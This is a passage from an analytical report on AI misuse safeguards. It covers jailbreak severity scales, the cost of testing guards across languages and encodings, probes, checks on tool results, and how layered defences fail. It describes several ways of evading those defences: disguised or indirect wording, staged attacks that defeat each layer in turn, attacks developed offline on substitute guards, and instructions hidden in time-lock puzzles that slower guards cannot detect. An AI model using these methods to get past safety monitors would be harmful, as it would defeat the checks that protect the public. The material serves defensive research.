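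This is also why a test for universal jailbreaks is weak evidence in the dispute. Fable 5 later did as well as any model in FAR.AI's test, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports no universal jailbreak on the two strongest models. But a guard can block every disguised request in such a test and still have trouble with a plain request that thousands of programmers send every day.

### Two drafts of a severity scale

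Anthropic said the episode had shown that there was no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. Developers had no common standard for deciding which flaws to fix first, and governments had none for deciding when to act. On 3 July, Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* that the company had published a draft severity scale within days of restoring Fable 5.

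Anthropic's draft rates jailbreaks on five levels, from informational to critical. A jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing beyond existing tools gets the lowest level. For any other jailbreak, assessors add up scores on four criteria to calculate a level, which they may then raise but not lower. Anthropic thus accepts part of the case for taking narrow jailbreaks seriously, since one reason for raising the level is a single very severe result, such as a new and hard-to-find vulnerability in widely used software, even if the method that produced it is narrow or unreliable.

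The Frontier Model Forum later released the similar scale mentioned above, the Jailbreak Rating Framework. Earlier in the year, the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) had described how its members set capability thresholds at which a model needs more safeguards. The new framework rates the failure of those safeguards. Version 1.0 is a draft open for comment until 21 December 2026 (Kumari, *Explained*), and the Forum advises against relying on it before then.

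Tom's Hardware describes what the lowest and highest scores mean for each of the four criteria.

| Criterion | 0 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing models and tools | Abilities similar to those of the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target and can't be adapted | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without redesign |
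| Ease of deployment | Needs constant guidance from a skilled person | A novice can use it to automate an attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Needs great expense, special access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The first two criteria measure severity and the last two measure likelihood. The framework combines them into a rating from low to critical. Capability gain counts most, because it sets a lower and an upper limit on the effect of the other scores. The developer should still deal with a flaw that scores zero, but ordinary procedures are enough.

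Both scales compare a jailbreak with the tools available at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it then would have been severe, but one that does so now gives the attacker no advantage, because every scanner detects it.

Anthropic has an interest in how this comparison works. It had just had to withdraw its two newest models over a finding that it considered no better than what other models could do, and its draft gives such findings the lowest rating. It is also a founding member of the Forum, although Tom's Hardware found no confirmation that it helped write the Forum's version. The comparison is still sensible, since a severity scale should measure the harm that a jailbreak adds, but the result depends heavily on who makes it and which tasks they use.

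### Scoring the Fable 5 jailbreak

The following scores are only an illustration. Neither the Forum nor Anthropic has published a rating of Amazon's finding under the new framework, and the public descriptions leave out details that an assessor would need.

| Criterion | If weaker models can match everything the method produces | If the method also reaches flaws that only the strongest models find |
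|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 | 2 or 3 |
| Capability scope | 1 | 1 |
| Ease of deployment | 2 | 2 |
| Ease of discovery | 2 | 2 |

The method gets one point for scope because it could probably work on other programs, but finding a vulnerability and demonstrating a related exploit are too closely related to count as two separate kinds of attack. It gets two for deployment because asking for a code repair takes little skill, but turning the answer into an attack takes more. It gets two for discovery because researchers found it within three days of the release, although it was not public at first. Another assessor could reasonably change any of these scores by a point.

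Those changes would matter much less than the first row. A recall looks excessive if there is no capability gain, because an ordinary repair would be enough. But if the gain is two or three, the same easy method would give the public some of the abilities Anthropic had reserved for vetted partners, and an urgent response would be much easier to defend.

Anthropic could test which column is right by trying Amazon's method on Fable 5, with its original guards, against vulnerabilities that Mythos 5 finds and weaker models miss. If the method found none of 50 such vulnerabilities, the rule of thumb used for the bounties would put its true success rate below about 6% with 95% confidence. If it found even a few, the comparison with weaker models would no longer support calling the gap minor.

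## What equal protection on every channel would require

Anthropic repaired Fable 5 by training a classifier on one reported technique. A developer who closes gaps only after someone reports them leaves each gap open to attackers until then. Closing gaps earlier requires a protection target for every channel and a way to check whether the system meets it.

### An equally low yield

An equal miss rate on every channel would be the wrong target. What matters to an attacker is the yield, the guard's miss rate *m* times the model's comprehension *u*. To keep the yield at or below a target *y*, the guard needs

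*m* ≤ *y*/*u*.

In the worked example with eleven channels, a target yield of 1% allows these miss rates:

| Channel | Comprehension | Highest acceptable miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nine main channels | 100% | 1% |
| Tenth channel | 70% | 1.4% |
| Eleventh channel | 5% | 20% |

If the developer also set a 1% limit for the eleventh channel, the guard would block more harmless requests there to prevent answers that the model can rarely give. But the 20% limit would be too high once a new model could read that channel better. If the new model understood the eleventh channel as well as the current one understands the tenth, the limit would be 1.4%.

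### 600,000 tests for one domain

Suppose a service accepts fifty languages, ten encodings (counting plain text as one) and four media, which makes 2,000 combinations. By the rule of thumb used for the bounties, 300 tests of one combination without a miss give 95% confidence that its miss rate is below about 1%. Testing every combination this way would take 600,000 tests for one domain, such as chemical weapons, and three million for the five domains in FAR.AI's test.

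At five cents an attempt, the price in the earlier example, 600,000 tests cost $30,000. The harder part is finding 300 sufficiently different requests, translating them well into fifty languages and grading the answers in each. The grading has to be repeated after every change to the model or the guard.

The test would fail many combinations that meet the requirement. A guard with a true miss rate of 0.1%, ten times better than required, gets through 300 tests without a miss only 74% of the time. If all 2,000 combinations had this miss rate, about 520 would fail. The test is also too lenient, because a combination with a miss rate of 1% would pass 5% of the time. To be 95% confident that all 2,000 have miss rates below 1%, the developer would need about 1,050 tests without a miss on each, or 2.1 million in total.

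A smaller plan starts with 30 tests per combination, or 60,000 in all. If a guard misses 10% of requests on a channel, 30 tests will reveal at least one miss 96% of the time. The developer can then concentrate on the combinations that the model can read and the guard missed at least once. This finds large gaps but can't rule out small ones.

Even the full programme would prove little about the guard's resistance to an adaptive attacker, because it estimates how often the guard misses requests like those in the test, while the attacker keeps only the versions that get through. *Antares-Smaug* (Khan and Akhil P, 2026) measured this effect on Laya, an open model that reads a text and picks one of several labelled options. Laya is not a misuse guard, but like one, it reads untrusted text and returns a verdict. With a filter that cleaned the text first, the average attack string changed 18% of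 Laya's correct answers to the attacker's choice, while an attacker who could try 34 strings on each item and keep the best succeeded on 84%.

### Normalisation and the forms it misses

Normalisation could reduce the 2,000 combinations to fifty languages in plain text, if the system decodes every encoding, transcribes speech and reads the text in images. The system has to decode input before checking it, as the IIS flaw showed. The main model should also receive the normalised text, since otherwise the guard and the model may again interpret the same request differently.

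Khan and Akhil P tested how well a text-cleaning filter works on unfamiliar attacks. They wrote 81 kinds of edit, including injected sentences and invisible or look-alike characters, and applied them to 566 synthetic texts. They built the filter using some families of edits, then froze its code before producing any results on the others. The filter reduced the success of attacks from the families it was built on by 72%, but reduced the success of unseen sentence attacks by only 27%.

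Retraining the model on the known families had the opposite strengths. It cut the success rate of unseen sentence attacks from 33% to 3%, but that of character edits, known and unseen combined, only from 25% to 20%. Cleaning and retraining may therefore complement each other. But neither withstood repeated tries. Against the retrained model, the average string succeeded 5% of the time and the best of 34 strings succeeded 58% of the time. The families were small and handwritten, so the exact percentages won't carry over to other systems.

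Disguised spelling may also be a smaller problem for leading models than indirect wording. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju (2026), in *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses*, sent altered versions of 81 harmful requests to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Symbol substitutions and split-up words drew less harmful information than the plain requests did, and some replies pointed out the disguise. Indirect wording drew more harmful information than the plain requests. Normalisation, which can undo symbol substitutions, doesn't help against indirect wording because there is no original spelling to restore.

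### Guards trained across languages

Even after the system has decoded everything, the guard still has to work in fifty languages. *CREST* trains its guard in 13 languages and relies on that training to carry over to the rest. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware AI, describes an open input guard trained on translations into 46 languages.

One guard's developers first trained it on English alone, and it missed far more harmful requests when they were translated. They then added translations of only the harmful examples, and the guard learned to treat non-Latin script itself as a sign of danger. It confidently flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today". They fixed this by translating each harmful example together with a harmless one on the same topic, so that the language no longer predicted the right verdict.

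Translation also introduced errors. One translating model refused a request in Swahili, and its refusal entered the training data labeled as harmless because the refusal filter checked only for English phrases. Another model repeated itself in more than 27% of its Yoruba output. The developers built filters for both errors, but such errors are most likely in languages where training data is already scarce.

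The developers applied encodings and jailbreak styles to English examples and translated only the plain ones, so the guard learned languages and encodings separately. Training on plain text in fifty languages and on ten encodings in English covers 59 of the 2,000 combinations in the grid, or about 3%. The guard may do well on the others, but its training doesn't ensure this.

On average across seven public tests, the smaller version missed 9.5% of harmful prompts and flagged 4.3% of harmless ones. The developers attribute most of the apparent misses to wrong labels in the tests. They may be right, but they are assessing their own product. Even the best open guards therefore seem to miss well over 1% of harmful prompts in ordinary, undisguised text.

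Coverage is narrower for answers. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S, 2026) presents the same company's output guard, whose multilingual version covers 17 languages. It scored 83.1 out of 100 on F1, a measure that combines misses and false alarms, compared with 78.1 for the best competing guard. If an attacker asks for the answer in a language outside those 17, the system relies mainly on the input guard and the model's own refusals.

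### Probes of the model's own activity

A probe doesn't need to learn fifty languages from scratch, because it reads the main model's internal activity after the model has interpreted the request. If *a* is the list of activity values at one token, a simple probe computes

*p* = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*),

where training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*, and σ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. As the model's comprehension of a channel improves, the probe's raw material should improve with it. Earlier research on refusals in low-resource languages supports this, since the models' activity still distinguished harmful requests that they failed to refuse.

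Cunningham and colleagues tested a probe of Claude Sonnet 4 on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work was not in the training data. It stopped more attacks than the smaller of two separate classifiers and almost as many as the larger, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against a probe that used all the model's layers, and more succeeded when the probe used fewer.

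A probe also takes very little compute. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model takes 377,000 operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter guard takes about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

The test used static attacks and did not compare languages or encodings, so the advantage on rare channels is still only a reasonable expectation. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers did. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) points out that other researchers have shown attackers can sometimes disguise internal activity too. A probe also requires access to the model's internals, so a company that rents someone else's model can't add one.

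### Checks on tool results

A guard that reads only the user's message misses instructions hidden in a web page or a stored note. *ChannelGuard* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) places a check at six points in a system where several models work together, including user input, tool results and memory. Each check compares every sentence with 20 known attack phrases and blocks the text if any sentence is too close in meaning to one of them.

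The check on tool results blocked all 30 attacks on each of five main models, but even without the check, none of the attacks had succeeded on four of the models and only two had on the fifth. Thirty tests without a miss are also consistent with a miss rate of up to about 10%.

The check on user input made a larger measurable difference. It was mainly responsible for cutting the success of direct attacks from 80% to 3% on one small open model and from 77% to 10% on another. When the researchers removed it but kept the five checks on other channels, the rates rose to 73% and 77%.

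The checks hardly affected attackers who knew the phrase list and reworded their instructions. Their success rates ranged from 57% to 67% both with and without the checks. So the phrase list is applied in the right places but matches too few attacks, and a guard that responds to meaning would have to replace it.

Hossain and colleagues also recorded what stopped each attack. Of 90 attacks through tools and memory on an unprotected GPT-5 system, the cloud provider's filter stopped 54 and the model resisted 36. A developer who moved that application to another provider could lose the filter's protection, which the researchers call "borrowed safety", without changing any code.

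Language affects this channel as well. In the tests on Laya, an English instruction inserted into a text led Laya to choose the attacker's option 30% of the time on the main test sets and 52% on a set in other languages. Khan and Akhil P did not establish why. A developer who tests tool results only in English could miss a gap this large.

### Closing a channel

A developer can close a channel it can't protect. In the example with eleven channels, closing the tenth reduces the attacker's best yield from 42% to 5%, the yield on the eleventh. To get the same reduction by improving the guard, the developer would have to cut the miss rate on the tenth channel from 60% to about 7%. Closing the eleventh as well reduces the best yield to 1% and affects almost nobody.

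The harm from closing a channel depends on who uses it. Banning an unusual encoding does little harm, as the comparison with code repair showed, and most of its few users can switch to plain text. If the tenth channel is Swahili, closing it takes the service away from everyone who speaks no other supported language. Closing speech excludes people who can't type, and closing images excludes blind users who want to know what a letter or a medicine label says. These users did nothing to cause the problem, and average user satisfaction would hide the harm to them because the change hardly affects the other 99% of traffic.

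A developer can limit the damage by closing a channel only for sensitive subjects, or by sending requests from that channel to a less capable model. The first option works only if the guard can recognise the subject, which is doubtful on a channel it reads badly. With the second, honest users still get an answer, though a worse one.

Removing an upload button reliably closes off a file format, but closing off a language or an encoding takes a detector, because either can arrive as ordinary text. The detector will miss some inputs, and the main model can still read the ones it misses.

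### What theory says about weaker guards

Some requests might escape every guard that has less computing power than the model. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that this can happen under certain assumptions:

- The guard can't see inside the model while it is in use.
- It runs significantly faster than the model.
- It has to accept harmless prompts with high probability, and there are many different ones.
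- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that anyone can create quickly but nobody can solve without a set amount of computation.

The main theorem is that for any program *G* that generates such harmless prompts, there is a model *M*′ and an attacker's program *G*′, with a running time similar to *G*'s, such that *M*′ gives harmful answers to the prompts from *G*′. No guard that runs significantly faster than *M*′ can tell the prompts from *G*′ apart from those from *G*.

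The proof uses the randomness with which a language model chooses among plausible next words. The attacker's program uses a puzzle to make those choices, and because the puzzle looks random, the result reads like a normal question about, say, gardening. The model *M*′ recovers the puzzle from the words, solves it and follows the instruction inside. The guard doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, and without the solution it can't detect that a puzzle is there.

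Normalisation is not a general solution to this problem. Ball and colleagues show a similar result for filters that may rewrite a prompt before passing it on. The result relies on watermarks, which are hidden patterns in text. A hidden instruction can survive a filter that makes only the kinds of edits a watermark can survive.

The theorem proves that such models exist, but not that any deployed model is one. Ball and colleagues accept that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way, but warn against dismissing the result for that reason. In 2016, an attacker stole more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum network through a flaw that experts had considered a theoretical curiosity.

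The main theorem does not rule out probes, because they read the model's internal activations. It also does not rule out a guard as powerful as the model, although Ball and colleagues ask why anyone with such a guard would still use the untrusted model, and who would check the guard. One practical reason to keep using the model is cost, since a developer could afford a much larger guard if it checked only a small share of traffic. In the final Anthropic system, the probe sent only about 5.5% of traffic to the more expensive classifier.

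Ball and colleagues note that output guards are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. They prove that a model can produce harmful answers that even a guard with more computing power can't distinguish from safe ones, but only where the harm is hard to judge, as with a business plan that quietly discriminates against some customers. Plain instructions for a weapon are closer to the easy case, though the disputes over dual-use questions show that many answers fall in between.

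### When layers fail together

Two guards that each miss 10% of harmful requests miss only 1% together if their errors are independent. If their misses have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, both miss a share of

*m*² + ρ × *m* × (1 − *m*).

| Correlation of misses | Both guards miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10% |

The worst case is a coverage gap that both guards share. Suppose neither guard can read an encoding used in 10% of the harmful test requests, and both catch everything else. Together they miss 10% of the requests, the same as either would alone. An attacker who uses only that encoding always gets past both.

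McKenzie and colleagues tested how well layered defences withstand a deliberate attack by putting an input guard and an output guard around Qwen3-14B, an open model. They set the thresholds so that the system refused 15% of harmless requests, which favoured the defence and which they admit is impractically high. The best guards reduced the success rate of the strongest static attack to 0% on a set of especially harmful requests.

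The researchers then used a staged attack, which finds a way past each layer separately and combines the results. It got harmful answers to 71% of the same requests, with up to 40 rewordings of each. Developing it took 507 hours on a high-end graphics processor. A second version, developed against a substitute system, succeeded on 33% of requests and took only 15 hours.

The layers still helped somewhat. The staged attack did worse than the simpler attack had on the unguarded model, partly because the added material distracted the model from the question. The guards were small open models, and the version of the attack developed on a substitute would fail against guards that check an answer while the model writes it, as Anthropic's do. But McKenzie and colleagues report that the general approach also revealed vulnerabilities in the deployed Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.

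The staged attack that reached 71% depends on knowing which layer blocked a request. McKenzie and colleagues therefore recommend making all refusals look alike and running blocked requests through the remaining stages, so that the response time doesn't reveal which layer blocked them. They also advise developers to train guards on private data and not to release the guards or closely related models, which would make it harder to develop attacks on a substitute.

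Dhahbi and Thimmaraju tried to find out which layer fails most often. They sorted 13 techniques by what each was meant to evade and ran 3,312 single-message tests. In their weighted success rate, a full answer counts as one point, a mostly harmful answer as two thirds of a point, and a partial leak as one third.

| What the attacker disguises | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
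| Nothing | 7% | 7% | 21% |
| Wording of the request | 10% | 8% | 22% |
| Purpose of the request | 62% | 45% | 72% |
| Wording of the answer | 87% | 51% | 78% |
| Purpose of the answer | 82% | 80% | 78% |

Dhahbi and Thimmaraju conclude that checks on answers are the weakest. The results don't fully support this, because the techniques aimed at answers also disguised the purpose of the request. On Claude and Gemini, disguising the wording of the answer added only six points to the result of giving a false purpose alone. The table shows more clearly that one kind of disguise can weaken several layers at once. The overall figure is 22.6% when only full answers count, but the weighting raises it to 52.7%.

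An output guard can miss the same attacks as an input guard even though it reads different text. Lenin and colleagues found that the first version of their output guard based its decisions mostly on the question. When they tested it on pairs of answers to the same question, one safe and one unsafe, it got only 13.9% of the pairs right. Nearly 98% of the unsafe answers in its training data were harmful from the first word, so the question was usually enough to predict the label. Such a guard adds little protection behind an input guard, because a disguised request that gets past one will probably get past the other.

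They corrected this with another 106,043 answers, about half of them safe. On six English tests, the guard's average F1 score rose from 72.8 to 83.6 and false positives fell by 38%.

Showing a guard both the question and the answer can help it recognize disguised answers, but also exposes it to tricks in the question. Anthropic's exchange classifiers see both because some disguised answers make sense only next to the question. McKenzie and colleagues kept the question from their output guard so that a trick that had fooled the input guard could not reach the output guard in the same form.

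Different kinds of guard are less likely to make the same errors than guards of the same kind. Cunningham and colleagues found that scores from their probe and a separate classifier were less correlated than scores from two separate classifiers. Combining the probe with a small classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers. They chose the best weighting for each pair using the test data, so the results may be slightly optimistic, but equal weights did almost as well.

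*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) reports a similar benefit for models that grade other models' answers. Attacks succeeded 73.8% of the time against one small model and 19.3% of the time against a majority vote of seven different models. The gain has to come from members that the attacks fooled less often, because if all seven had failed independently 73.8% of the time, the majority would have failed about 92% of the time.

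### The price in false positives

Every added guard also makes mistakes on harmless requests. Suppose a developer covers its channels with twenty detectors, each with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and any of them can block a request. If their errors are independent, they block

1 − 0.999²⁰ ≈ 2%

of harmless traffic. On a service with a million requests a day, that is almost 20,000 wrongly blocked requests. To match the 0.05% refusal rate of Anthropic's final system, each detector could wrongly block only about one request in 40,000.

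The detectors wrongly flag fewer requests in total if their mistakes fall on the same requests, or if each detector runs only on its own channel. A detector for encoded text, for example, need not examine a typed question. But in that case, each detector's mistakes affect the users of its channel.

Requiring two guards to agree before blocking reduces false positives but lets more attacks through. If each guard independently misses 10% of harmful requests, 19% get through, because a miss by either guard is enough. Averaging the guards' scores, as Anthropic does, is usually a better compromise, because a very confident score from one guard can outweigh an uncertain score from the other.

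False-positive rates don't carry over reliably between languages and tasks either. Khan and Akhil P set one check's threshold to give a 5% false-positive rate on familiar data. On a new task and on texts in other languages, the rate rose to between 8% and 18%. Equal protection could mean equal miss rates or equal false-positive rates, and the two can conflict. If a guard separates harmful from harmless requests less well in Amharic than in English, a developer can give both languages the same miss rate only by blocking more harmless requests in Amharic. Moving the threshold can't reduce this conflict, though better training data can.

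### The traces of a search

A developer who records failed attempts can use them as evidence that someone is searching for a gap. The common saying that a defender has to close every gap while an attacker needs only one holds for a single answer from a system that keeps no such records.

Suppose 20 of the 2,000 combinations are weak, and the attacker doesn't know which. An attacker who tries them in random order reaches the first weak one after about 95 combinations on average. At three tries each, that takes about 285 requests, and the guard blocks nearly all of them. If the service closes an account after five blocked requests, the search uses up almost 60 accounts. Rate limits, which cap how many requests an account can send in a given time, also slow the search.

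At a false-positive rate of 0.05%, an ordinary user who sends 100 harmless requests a day would be wrongly blocked about once every 20 days. But false positives are concentrated in certain subjects. Anthropic's early guards blocked 26% of one set of graduate-level chemistry questions, so a chemist who asked 20 of them would reach the limit of five blocks in a single session. An automatic ban would therefore hit specialists whose questions resemble an attacker's, so the service needs human review or an appeals process.

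An attacker who has found a gap still has to use it without being noticed. If the guard catches only 5% of harmful requests on the weak channel, an attacker who asks 50 harmful questions will trigger at least one alarm 92% of the time. One alarm is weak evidence on a service where honest users trigger 500 a day, but it can lead a reviewer to check the rest of the conversation. The developer can also run improved guards over stored conversations to find successful attacks that the original guard missed.

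There is good evidence that jailbreaks have become harder to find on some systems. AISI reported that the time needed to find one for biological misuse rose from ten minutes to seven hours, roughly 40-fold. The British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, repeats the 40-fold figure without mentioning that it covers only one kind of misuse. AISI limits the trend to certain models and categories.

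Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* quotes AISI as saying that differences in robustness usually reflect how much effort and money a company has put into its defences. That fits the results of AISI's competition, where a model's capability was only weakly related to its robustness. It also means the next model won't automatically be more robust.

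These times measure how well safeguards resist experts, not how well a company detects and bans attackers. An authorised tester presumably has less to fear from a ban than a criminal does, so a real attacker might need longer. Even so, a few hours of work would hardly deter a determined group.

Free accounts make monitoring less effective, because an attacker can send a few bad requests from each account and never reach the limit on any of them. The developer then has to link accounts through payment details, devices or similarities between requests. Requiring proof of identity would help, but it would also shut out honest people who have no suitable documents or want to ask a medical question anonymously.

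McKenzie and colleagues expect monitoring to catch an attack less often when it is developed offline, though they did not measure this. In the staged attack that reached 71%, a single run against one layer took 1,024 rounds of 16 requests each, more than 16,000 queries that a provider could notice. The version developed on a substitute needed at most 40 queries for each harmful request, because the researchers ran the search on their own computers.

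Open releases make such substitutes easier to obtain. Davies says that open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones, and anyone can practise on them without an account. Open guards such as HaloGuard give small developers protection in languages they could not cover alone, but attackers can download the same guard and test requests against it as often as they like. Developers can keep that protection and reduce the risk by retraining the guard on private data, so that a request that passes the public version might not pass the retrained one.
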